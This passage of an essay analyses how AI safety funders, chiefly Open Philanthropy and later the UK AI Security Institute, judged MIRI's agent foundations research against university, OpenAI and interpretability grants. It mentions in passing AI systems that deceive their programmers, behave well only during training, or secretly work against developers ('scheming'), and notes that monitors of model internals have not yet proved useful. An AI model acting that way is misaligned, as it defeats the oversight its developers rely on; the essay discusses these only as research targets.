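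An adviser who read the inductive coherence paper gave double Q-learning as a different example of good research. Q-learning, a popular method for training AI systems by reward, systematically overestimates how good its options are, and double Q-learning had recently been developed to correct this. The adviser wanted more work like this, on whether a particular system behaves reasonably, and less on what an idealised reasoner would do given unlimited time. Soares did not dispute that such work was useful, but he expected machine-learning researchers to do it anyway, so he thought MIRI would add more elsewhere.

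The reviewers mostly found the progress in the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the work overall to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The Fallenstein and Kumar paper was the clear exception. Its outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

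MIRI also faced many of the challenges to validity that experimenters usually face. An academic found several gaps in the main proof of the online-learning paper, and MIRI published clarifications. Another suspected that any algorithm for inductive coherence would be hopelessly slow, since the running time of the one in the paper grows double-exponentially. Soares replied that he was not looking for a practical algorithm. He considered even an extremely slow one progress, because the existing theories of ideal inductive reasoning cannot run on any computer.

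MIRI had predicted much of this. Before the review, it told Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Soares estimated an 8% chance that the outside reviewers would think the online-learning paper was good, and a 20% chance for the inductive coherence paper. When the reviews arrived, MIRI called them "generally negative" and said the criticisms were reasonable. It also noted that it had made its predictions with low confidence.

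If MIRI was right, the reviews had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should have changed Open Philanthropy's mind very little. But this argument gives a funder no reason to be optimistic. Yudkowsky had written beforehand that the techniques people eventually use in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, and that reviewers who had not spent years on the problem would think they could have come up with them. That may be true of the best ideas in the field, but reviewers would react the same way to a trivial idea. Open Philanthropy said it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews beyond the long conversations it was already having.

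### Why MIRI still received $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations, and in September 2016 MIRI announced that it had received a one-year grant of $500,000. Open Philanthropy's staff thought they could have made a case for any annual figure between nothing and $1.5 million.

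Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with its papers. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem in depth since at least 2001, when few others were, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. It had also encouraged other people to enter the field, and its staff had spent far more time on the review than charities usually do. Other reasons came from uncertainty about the research itself. Open Philanthropy did not fully trust its own evaluation, wanted a greater variety of approaches in the field, and thought MIRI was less likely than most researchers to get money elsewhere.

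Besides its complaints about the research, Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment. It was also concerned that almost nobody at MIRI had practical experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers had an intuition that safety research would work best in close contact with the latest AI systems, but the 2016 explanation includes little argument for this.

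Gregory Lewis, a longstanding sceptic of MIRI, argued with its staff about the review later that year. He thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair, given how MIRI had selected the papers. But he found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, because Dewey had spent 100 hours on the agenda and both Dewey and Christiano had worked with MIRI before. Lewis thought that if MIRI could not convince people like them, the likelier explanation was that its research was not very good. He said that blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI seem closer to a mystical tradition than to a research group.

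Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, pointed out that Open Philanthropy had left out the one paper MIRI had sent that was written for an academic audience. Soares blamed himself for much of the confusion. Dewey had asked him what specific failure an AI system would exhibit if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer directly instead of explaining that MIRI mostly did not choose its problems by working backwards from specific failures. Midway through the review, Dewey wrote down what he had understood so far, and Soares discovered how many of his points had not come across.

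Soares's account is believable, and it suggests that the demand for relevance took a form that suited engineers better than mathematicians, since an engineer can often name the failure a repair is meant to prevent. But Lewis had a point too, because a funder has to decide eventually, and 100 hours is a long time to spend on one applicant.

### Dewey's estimates

Dewey published his reasoning about HRAD in 2017. He and his colleagues had tried to write down detailed arguments for the work but had not found them very persuasive, so he relied on a simple argument that starts from the claim that advanced AI will have enormous effects and that people may be unable to intervene after some point. If its designers have no satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes, and even a minor one could lead to a catastrophe. So researchers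 should begin by finding such an account.

Dewey saw this as a kind of basic-science defence, the argument that a system is worth understanding deeply even if nobody can foresee an application. He took the argument seriously, since Faraday, Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing had all found important, hard-to-predict truths by working on things that struck them as unexplained. He also agreed with MIRI that the existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying. But he doubted that HRAD was good basic science. If it were, he would have expected a reasonable number of outside AI researchers to recognise it, even if their tastes were different, and few had.

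Dewey also knew of no case where a complete axiomatic theory had helped anyone explain or repair a real AI system. The nearest thing to HRAD was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer can run. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he thought inspiration was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI was claiming. If HRAD was going to apply to advanced systems, he would have expected early HRAD results to apply to current systems, especially if advanced systems resembled current ones.

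He estimated about a 20% chance that mature HRAD work would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if they did relatively little other alignment research. He then lowered this to about 10% because he expected other research, mainly on training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, to leave less for HRAD to contribute. In terms of the funding rule, the lower figure accounted for how much success would add to everyone else's work. He considered 10% the figure that mattered for the decision.

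Dewey examined this alternative much less closely than HRAD. He thought there was about a 75% chance that other research was more promising, but admitted that his arguments were loose and that researchers had done little work on some of the hardest parts. His main defence was that learning from people seemed to fit well with existing AI and did not look vastly harder than what AI systems could already learn to do. This is a respectable reason for a higher prior, but if he had found as many problems with the alternative as with HRAD, his reduction from 20% to 10% might have been half as large.

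He also overlooked a lack of advocates in another case. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers supported it, which he attributed to poor communication and social dynamics. He had some grounds for treating HRAD differently, because a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory thought highly of it, and he knew of no similar group of AI researchers who admired HRAD.

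Dewey weighed all this against the fact that other funders and AI researchers were likely to neglect HRAD, so Open Philanthropy's support could make a large difference if the work turned out to matter. He also gave considerable weight to the optimism of MIRI's researchers, whose judgement he respected, and thought it would be wrong to give as little as a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was. He was therefore excited to support some HRAD work, but was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to do more of it. He never said how much HRAD's neglect should count in its favour, although under the funding rule enough neglect can make up for a low chance of success.

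Soares replied that Dewey's summary was decent, but that he was less worried about minor bugs than about small early decisions that make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a choice its designers made in the early 1970s that still causes security holes. He gave the work of Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Judea Pearl as examples of useful basic theory. He thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using.

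Dewey asked which failures HRAD would prevent. MIRI answered that it had many foreseeable failures in mind, such as an AI system deceiving its programmers, and expected a better basic understanding to help with all of them at once. This answer doesn't resolve Dewey's doubt, because Shannon's theory is a good precedent for HRAD only if HRAD resembles it.

### The grants of 2017 and 2019

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was that a machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had reviewed the logical induction result and thought very highly of it. The researcher had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers shared that opinion. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's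 technical work. It was also less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI too strongly, because by then it had made several other grants in AI safety.

Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, because of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. The new grant was worth two and a half times as much per year as the old one. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally offer a comparable grant on the basis of one favourable review alone, but this review supplied the kind of evidence that Dewey had said was missing. Lewis had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI would not be more favourable. Lewis lost, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

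Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019, a total that includes money added that November. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The grant supplemented the 2017 one, so if MIRI spread both evenly, it had about $2.6 million a year from Open Philanthropy while they overlapped. Open Philanthropy granted a further $7,703,750 in 2020. In 2016, it had said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. It did get one enthusiastic reviewer, but its 2019 explanation was much shorter and mentioned no new review of MIRI's papers.

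### The OpenAI grant

Critics of the MIRI review often compare it with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. In March 2017, six months after giving MIRI $500,000, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $30 million for OpenAI over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that mostly worked on advancing AI. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its work on safety and governance.

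The case for the grant depended on this partnership. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It also expected to achieve more by working closely with OpenAI than by "supporting any particular line of research". Its account of the investigation describes visits to OpenAI's office and conversations with OpenAI's leaders, Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers and other organisations, but does not mention a review of OpenAI's papers.

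Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties. Amodei and Christiano, two of the four advisers who had judged MIRI's work, were by then OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The advisers' views were a large part of why Open Philanthropy ranked OpenAI among the two AI groups most suitable for a partnership. A funder worried about impartiality would have wanted a more independent check on the OpenAI grant than on MIRI's, though none of this proves that the decision was wrong.

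Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy was trading its reputation for the seat. The $30 million grant was only about 3% of the money OpenAI expected to have, so he thought OpenAI must mainly want the endorsement of a respected funder of AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and he thought its size made the other recipients look unimportant. A commenter objected that Hoffman had explained everything by social status without ruling out simpler explanations, such as that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend $30 million and nobody else could use that much. Hoffman replied that this simpler explanation would contradict the one Open Philanthropy had given.

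Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI mostly paid for influence over the laboratory, not for a research programme, so the gap between it and MIRI's $500,000 is weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy judged research agendas. It could have thought MIRI's theorems were better than anything OpenAI had written about safety and still wanted the seat on OpenAI's board. The grant does show that Open Philanthropy would accept a very uncertain theory of impact when the possible benefits were large enough, since nobody in 2017 could have demonstrated that a board seat would make OpenAI safer.

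### Research grants to universities

Grants to university researchers make a fairer comparison, because Open Philanthropy was paying for alignment research in each case. It made the first in August 2016, shortly before MIRI's, giving $5,555,550 over five years to help Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. The centre planned to study questions such as how a machine could infer what people value from text and video of their behaviour.

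Open Philanthropy mostly defended this grant as a way to build the field. It argued that a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to work on safety and would give the subject more standing. It also said Russell seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior academic it knew of. It described several conversations with Russell but no review of his papers. It forecast a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's advisers. The forecast covered the centre's growth and standing, not whether its research had made AI safer.

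Percy Liang's grant at Stanford is the closest match to MIRI's, since Open Philanthropy also asked him about relevance. It asked him to describe the problems he wanted to study, why he thought they were important and how he might make progress. Two technical advisers then reviewed the proposal for Open Philanthropy, which gave him $1,337,600 over four years. Dewey led the investigation, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*. Liang had also received $25,000 for the time he spent on the process, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*. Part of MIRI's first grant similarly compensated its staff for their time.

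Liang planned to start with topics such as defending machine-learning systems against inputs designed to fool them, and getting systems to recognise what they do not know. He thought he could make progress that experiments would verify, and that the general principles he found were reasonably likely to apply to catastrophic risks. Whether they did apply would be much harder to evaluate. MIRI similarly hoped that general principles found in a simple setting would carry over to dangerous systems. The advisers disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about parts of his plan, but still recommended the grant. Open Philanthropy decided to leave the disagreements open and discuss them over time.

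Open Philanthropy was even more relaxed about the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. It gave $2.4 million over four years to Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau, Doina Precup and their colleagues, although some advisers had reservations about Bengio's research plan. It was "not especially concerned" (Open Philanthropy, 2017), because it thought researchers in a new field would naturally disagree about which directions were most promising. It valued Bengio's laboratory partly because so many talented researchers passed through it, and it expected the grant to be worthwhile even if he did exactly what he had proposed.

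The shortest explanation is for a grant that Dewey investigated in October 2017, the same month as MIRI's $3.75 million grant. Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan at Berkeley received $1,450,016 to study how a badly specified objective can make a robot misbehave. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* describes the project and its goals in a few sentences. The goals were to build a pipeline of young researchers, make technical progress and help the field grow. The page links to the professors' account of the project but does not describe any outside review.

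The table compares these grants with MIRI's and OpenAI's. The annual figures assume that recipients spread the money evenly.

| Grant | Amount | Review that Open Philanthropy described | Main argument for relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, Berkeley (August 2016) | $5,555,550 over 5 years ($1.11m a year) | Conversations with Russell | An academic centre would build the field |
| MIRI (2016) | $500,000 for 1 year | Reviews by 4 advisers and 8 academics; about 100 hours by Dewey; a day-long meeting | Small chance of high value, variety of approaches, past contributions |
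| OpenAI (March 2017) | $30m over 3 years ($10m a year) | Visits and conversations, including with advisers | Influence over a leading AI developer |
| Liang, Stanford (May 2017) | $1,337,600 over 4 years ($0.33m a year) | Written proposal, with reviews by 2 advisers | General principles from testable work; training students |
| Montreal (July 2017) | $2.4m over 4 years ($0.60m a year) | Conversations with Bengio, his students and advisers | Strong laboratory and talent pipeline |
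| Levine and Dragan, Berkeley (October 2017) | $1,450,016 over 4 years ($0.36m a year) | None | Technical progress and training students |
| MIRI (October 2017) | $3.75m over 3 years ($1.25m a year) | One very positive outside review, added to the 2016 material | A better-supported chance of extreme value |

### Two readings of the record

MIRI faced more scrutiny. Open Philanthropy had two advisers review Liang's proposal, but its evaluation of MIRI involved twelve reviewers and a 100-hour investigation. Some of the difference may be in what Open Philanthropy chose to publish, since it could have reviewed a grant carefully and explained it only briefly. Liang, Bengio and Russell had also spent years publishing in fields where other experts could check their work. MIRI had less of a record like this, so a careful funder had reason to examine its papers more closely.

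Open Philanthropy's handling of its advisers' doubts about relevance is harder to explain away. When they had reservations about parts of Bengio's plan, it regarded disagreement as normal in a young field. MIRI worked in the same field, but the advisers' doubts about its research were a main reason for refusing it the larger grant. Those doubts were more serious, because the advisers thought the whole of agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led quickly to transformative AI. Even so, nobody seems to have asked Bengio or Levine to show how their work would help with a system far more capable than the ones they were studying.

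The renewal terms differed as well. To keep its support after two years, MIRI would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the relevance of its research, impressive results from its newer machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit. Bengio's renewal could be at risk if he spent half or more of the money on directions that Open Philanthropy did not find particularly promising. Liang was most likely to lose support if he or his students decided that alignment did not suit them. Open Philanthropy later renewed Liang's funding with $1.5 million over three years. CHAI received $11,955,246 over five years, according to *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a grant record from Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy helped give away.

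The review can also be read as generous to MIRI. Open Philanthropy put great effort into understanding MIRI's research, remained unconvinced, and funded it anyway. A stricter funder would have rejected an applicant whose main work its own advisers thought unlikely to matter, regardless of what the applicant had done for the field in 2001. Open Philanthropy said MIRI's first grant was about the size it expected to offer good academics, but that MIRI's research alone was not worth as much as theirs. From October 2017, MIRI received more per year than any of the university projects in the table. MIRI got strong credit for adding variety and doing neglected work, as it should under the funding rule, but Liang did not get similar credit.

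I think the evidence fits Open Philanthropy demanding more proof from MIRI better than it fits a higher bar for funding. An impartial funder would do much the same if it thought MIRI was unlikely to succeed but could be very valuable if it did. The case for impartiality is weakest on relevance, because Open Philanthropy let university researchers leave largely undefended the step from current systems to dangerous ones. It could accept this because it expected much of the benefit of those grants to come from the students they trained. Dewey gave HRAD less credit for bringing people into the field, since few AI researchers supported it and it was therefore a poor way to attract more of them. An agenda that was already popular could earn a grant partly through its popularity, while MIRI had to rely more on its theorems or its history.

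## What funders have asked for and paid for since 2021

Open Philanthropy judged MIRI, Stanford and Montreal individually. In 2021 it also invited alignment proposals through an open call. In such a call, the funder decides which kinds of research matter and publishes the list before anyone applies. Researchers whose work is on the list mostly don't have to explain how it would make advanced AI safe, which MIRI had so much trouble doing.

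### The 2021 call and the case for interpretability

Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal ran Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals. They wanted projects that used deep learning systems and fit one of four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful AI. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years, and proposals were due on 10 January 2022. Someone who wanted to study logical uncertainty, or the innate rewards in the brainstem, had no direction that fit, however good their argument. Open Philanthropy also made grants outside the call, as it had done earlier for MIRI.

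Each direction came with a document describing its research. Chris Olah, one of the four advisers on MIRI's papers in 2016, wrote the one on interpretability and had led much of the research it recommended. Olah (2021) divided safety failures into known and unknown ones. Developers can test for failures they anticipate and correct them with human feedback, but neither step helps with a failure that nobody thought of, such as a model that behaves well only during training. Programmers find unforeseen faults in ordinary software by reading the code. If researchers could translate a neural network's parameters into algorithms that people understand, auditors could do the same for AI.

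Olah had some evidence that this could work. Researchers had looked inside CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found neurons related to religion, pregnancy, mental health and other sensitive attributes. One neuron that responded to Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. Work on machine learning bias mostly covered a few categories such as race and gender, so researchers using interpretability had found problems that people were not generally looking for.

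Because this argument had already been made, applicants had little left to prove about relevance. Olah wrote that the funder wanted work that "generically makes progress towards mechanistically understanding neural networks", although some questions related to safety would be of particular interest. An applicant could propose to study how an image classifier detects curves without mentioning superhuman AI.

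Olah acknowledged that nobody fully understood any non-trivial neural network. Researchers had come closest with an image classifier called InceptionV1, having reverse engineered about 30% of its neurons. The largest circuit anyone had worked out contained about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a language model. Even a complete account of one modern network would leave researchers far from a general method.

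Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund the first steps of a chain whose later steps did not exist yet. Its case for interpretability resembles the basic-science defence of MIRI's work that Dewey considered in 2017 and found unpersuasive. The comparison is imperfect because different people wrote the two assessments four years apart, and because Olah could point to results on working networks, which Dewey had looked for in HRAD and not found. But Olah also used his document to answer the demand for relevance for interpretability as a whole, and agent foundations had no such advocate in this call.

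Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists the total for the resulting grants, awarded in April 2022, as $14,459,002. An earlier version of the page listed the total as $15,700,072. The interpretability recipients that Open Philanthropy named included David Bau at Northeastern University, Roger Grosse at the University of Toronto and Surya Ganguli at Stanford.

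### What the 2025 call required of each area

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months and had a much longer list, with 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy marked eight as areas it was especially eager to fund and three as areas with a high bar. It expected to fund some work outside the list but said it would prioritize applications within it.

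Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy warned that it might later ask any applicant to connect their proposal to its two motivations, making language-model agents of nearly human ability safe and finding techniques that would still work on superintelligence. But Open Philanthropy's (2025) longer guide to the 21 areas set very different requirements for different kinds of work, as the five examples in the table show. "Inductive biases" are the tendencies that lead training to find one solution and not another, and "scheming" is when an AI secretly works against its developers.

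| Area | Status | What applicants had to show about relevance | Other requirements or preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding feature representations (interpretability) | Unmarked | Which weakness of the leading method the project would address | Ideally, checks that the model really represents the feature |
| Applications of interpretability | Starred | A useful goal, such as steering a model's behaviour | Comparison with the best methods that do not look inside the model |
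| Theory of inductive biases | Unmarked | That the work could feasibly apply to systems like language models | Checks that real networks do not commonly violate the theory |
| Foundational research on agency | High bar | That the work could help people understand the risks and how to reduce them | A strong record in philosophically difficult fields; ideally, experiments |
| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence | High bar | How the agenda would prevent or mitigate scheming if all its bets paid off | A strong record; a strong case that the central problems are tractable |

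The funding rule explains why applicants in a listed area don't have to argue that their work is relevant. When Open Philanthropy put feature-finding on its list, it had already decided that success there was valuable enough to fund, so applicants only had to argue about p, the chance of success. A moonshot applicant also had to argue about V, the value of success.

This is fair if the funder's own argument is good, and having a hundred interpretability researchers write out the same case would waste time. But a moonshot proposal fails if its theory of impact is poor, while no individual interpretability applicant is likely to lose a grant because the field's shared theory of impact is poor. The choice of areas therefore matters a great deal. Open Philanthropy said it had favoured areas its grant evaluators knew, and did not claim that these were objectively the most important ones.

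Some of the work listed in the call had only a loose connection to danger. Neural networks handle new data much better than learning theory can guarantee, and Open Philanthropy was interested in projects to close this gap. It admitted that such questions "aren't directly related to risks from powerful AI", but hoped that answering them would produce better theories of how networks learn. An agent foundations researcher could make a similar argument about theories of agency, but would have to meet a high bar. This is the clearest sign in the call of unequal treatment on relevance. The best defence of this treatment is that researchers can already test theories of how networks learn on real networks.

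Interpretability research also faced more conditions than it had in 2021. Open Philanthropy noted that methods that look inside a model had rarely beaten methods that use only its inputs and outputs. In one experiment it cited, researchers tried to reduce a model's bias by adjusting its internal features and did no better than they could by rewording the prompt. Open Philanthropy therefore required applicants proposing applied interpretability work to compare their methods with ones that don't look inside the model. It set a similar requirement for proposals to monitor a model's internal activity, because it knew of no case where such monitors had yet proved useful for realistic oversight.

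Provable safety had no area of its own on the list. Open Philanthropy named one cluster "Trust from first principles" and compared its aim to the validated theories behind nuclear power plants and rockets, but both areas in the cluster were about the behaviour of trained networks. Brain-like AGI safety had the further problem that every project had to study large language models or offer insights that might plausibly transfer to them, and Byrnes considers these models outside his subject.

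Shard theory was in a better position because Open Philanthropy's list included some of its questions in different terms, such as whether language models have stable goals and when a model is likely to optimise directly for reward. A shard theorist could apply for funding to work on either question without defending shard theory.

### Why some areas faced a high bar

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for its high bar on both conceptual research, including work on agency, and new, more transparent kinds of language model. It thought both areas had historically had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to [their] tractability", and it worried that it lacked the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It had the same worry about moonshots, and said that area had also failed to make clear progress.

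The high bar also applied to designing more transparent models, which is part of interpretability, so it was not reserved for heterodox work. Open Philanthropy was also open to theory. One of its starred areas was the mathematical problem of estimating the probability of behaviour too rare to find by sampling, and it especially recommended this area to researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds.

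The first reason is about p, and a funder may properly act on it if the history supports it. MacDermott's reply that few people have worked on agent foundations for long applies equally here. The second reason is stranger because it concerns the evaluators rather than the research, but it can still lead an impartial funder to refuse one of two equally good proposals.

Suppose that two proposals would be equally valuable if they succeeded, that each has a 10% chance of success, and that a funder pays only for proposals with at least a 20% chance. The first proposal's reviewer is an expert in its field who praises 60% of the proposals that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail. Her praise triples the odds of success, which raises the chance to 25%, so the funder pays for the proposal. The second proposal's reviewer knows its field less well and praises 50% of the proposals that would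 succeed and a third of those that would fail. His praise multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the chance to about 14%, so the funder turns the proposal down.

The funder has not applied a double standard, because his praise is weaker evidence. But the second applicant has lost a grant because of who works for the funder. If the funder then focuses on areas its staff know, it will have few chances to learn about the others. The obvious remedy is to find reviewers who know the field, as Open Philanthropy tried to do for MIRI in 2016.

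### Funders with different tastes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had different preferences when it opened its Alignment Project fund on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). Governments, charities and companies including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the fund. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated.

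UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* is ordered roughly from the most theoretical work to the most empirical. Many of its questions are about scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise an AI whose work they cannot easily check. In one version, two AI systems debate and a person judges. UK AISI also welcomed projects outside the list if they addressed how to stop an AI from carrying out dangerous actions it attempts, or how to design an AI that does not attempt them.

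According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, reviewers would judge each first-stage application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team. All applicants filled in the same form, which suggested that they explain why their problem mattered and how it related to the fund's priorities. Mathematicians and economists therefore had to show relevance too, but those working on a listed question could use the funder's own argument for why it mattered, as interpretability researchers could in Olah's call.

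The actionability criterion may have been harder for some theorists to meet. UK AISI wanted "clear, tangible outputs", a plan for getting the findings to people who could use them, and some consideration of what industry or regulators needed. The rule was the same for everyone, but someone with a new way to test language models could meet it easily, while someone trying to define what an agent is would find it much harder. The two might also have been judged by different standards at the full application stage, because UK AISI let each funder in the coalition score those applications by its own criteria.

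UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of all applications but 59% of the shortlist. Its staff helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their theories of change, also called theories of impact. This is a gentler way to ask about relevance than MIRI experienced, because a shortlisted applicant with a good idea but a muddled explanation gets help clarifying it before the final decision.

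The winners included Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists who planned to study how the rules and incentives around an AI system affect its behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who had also received an interpretability grant after the 2021 call, won funding to make the results of AI training more predictable, using a method whose search for solutions follows a known probability distribution. Both projects are theoretical, but neither is agent foundations in MIRI's sense, so a funder that supports theoretical work may not support every unconventional agenda.

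The announcement gave the fund's total as £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and promised another round in summer 2026. By August 2026, UK AISI's page for *The Alignment Project* said applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

Smaller funders can weigh other things, such as an applicant's record. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individuals, gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford, where he planned to focus on technical AI governance. Its stated reasons included his perfect undergraduate grades, six graduate-level courses and experience with alignment research. These are mostly credentials, which are easier to earn in a field with courses and internships than in one with a handful of researchers. But one grant cannot show how the fund treats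 any particular agenda.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder, has supported some work that Open Philanthropy's 2025 call did not list. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) names the fund as a backer of guaranteed safe AI, along with ARIA, a British government research agency, and Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. So a funder can support an agenda that its call does not list.

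### Staff and money by agenda

Arb Research also estimated how many full-time-equivalent staff each agenda had. Its team processed every alignment paper on a major preprint site, every Alignment Forum post and a year of Twitter posts, but spent only about two hours on each entry. The table shows some of the results. "Sparse coding" is a branch of interpretability in which researchers try to break a network's internal activity into separate concepts.

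| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff | Funders that Arb Research named |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and similar ways of adjusting a model's behaviour | More than 500 | Most of the industry |
| Reverse engineering neural networks | 100–200 | None |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | Leading AI companies, Long-Term Future Fund, Coefficient Giving and others |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–100 | ARIA, Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund and others |
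| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 | Astera Institute |

The previous year's edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), put evaluations at more than 100. These figures are rough. Arb Research warned that its team specialized in almost none of the areas, used only public information, and mostly captured work on problems that are easy to write a paper about. The last limit could make the review undercount heterodox research in particular. Coefficient Giving, which funds many of the agendas, also paid for the review.

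Adding the interpretability figures together would count some researchers more than once, because people such as Neel Nanda appear under several headings. The range for guaranteed safe AI is so wide that the agenda could have as many people as reverse engineering or a twentieth as many. But the gap between RLHF and brain-like AGI safety is at least a hundredfold, which is too large for any plausible error to close.

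An outside tally of grants has similar limits. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) counted $28 million in technical safety grants from Open Philanthropy that year and assigned 68% of it to evaluations and benchmarks. The analyst spent a few hours on it and classified most grants by name alone, and the database did not yet include every grant for the year. Many of the evaluations grants also came from Open Philanthropy's separate call for such work, so the 68% partly reflects what it had asked people to send.

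Staff numbers and funding don't measure how strictly anyone judged an agenda. AI companies employ hundreds of people on RLHF because it makes models more useful to customers, and those people never had to convince a grantmaker. Arb Research lists Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, among the safety researchers at Google DeepMind, so company hiring can also shift a researcher's time from an unconventional agenda to a mainstream one.

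The number of applicants also affects how a budget is divided. If a funder receives 200 interpretability proposals and 10 equally good ones on agent foundations, and accepts 10% of each, it will fund 20 interpretability projects and one on agent foundations. Even if it favours agent foundations and accepts 20% of those proposals, it will fund ten times as many interpretability projects. A funder may also believe, with or without good reason, that one agenda is less likely to succeed. All of these would produce a lopsided budget, but only the last concerns how the funder judges proposals.

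### The missing data on rejected proposals

Acceptance rates for each agenda would be more informative, but they could still be misleading. In 2025, Open Philanthropy advised anyone choosing between several areas to avoid those with a high bar. People who applied in high-bar areas anyway may have been unusually committed or had unusually strong proposals. If so, Open Philanthropy could have accepted the same share of applications in every area while holding those in high-bar areas to a stricter standard.

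Reviewers' separate scores for relevance and chance of success would help more, because outsiders could use them to compare proposals that narrowly won or lost funding. Outsiders would also need to see some of the proposals, since a biased reviewer might give an agency proposal a low relevance score.

UK AISI probably has much of this information already. Applicants had to choose the priority area that best fitted their project, and reviewers judged them all on the same five criteria. The results announcement gives total numbers of applications, shortlisted proposals and grants, but not the numbers for each area. Open Philanthropy sorted the recipients from its 2021 call by research direction, but a list of recipients does not show how many people applied in each direction or why the others were rejected. Publishing figures for areas with only three or four applicants would raise privacy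 concerns, which a funder could reduce by grouping areas into broader categories such as theory and experiment.

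## Must the work apply to today's systems? Agent foundations, brain-like AGI and shard theory

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals required every project to be relevant to large language models. Critics have asked much the same of agent foundations, brain-like AGI safety and shard theory, none of which began with such models. Agent foundations researchers mostly answered with arguments. Byrnes, who works on brain-like AGI safety, replied that language models are the wrong systems to study, and the shard theorists ran experiments.

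### Whether intelligence has a simple theory

Richard Ngo was a prominent sceptic of agent foundations before he changed his mind. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate he started, credits him with introducing the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 and adds that people disagree even about what the disagreement is. Ngo used the phrase for a mindset he associated with agent foundations and did not share. In his account, a realist about rationality thinks intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a precise equation, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no biologist can write down a simple formula for an animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

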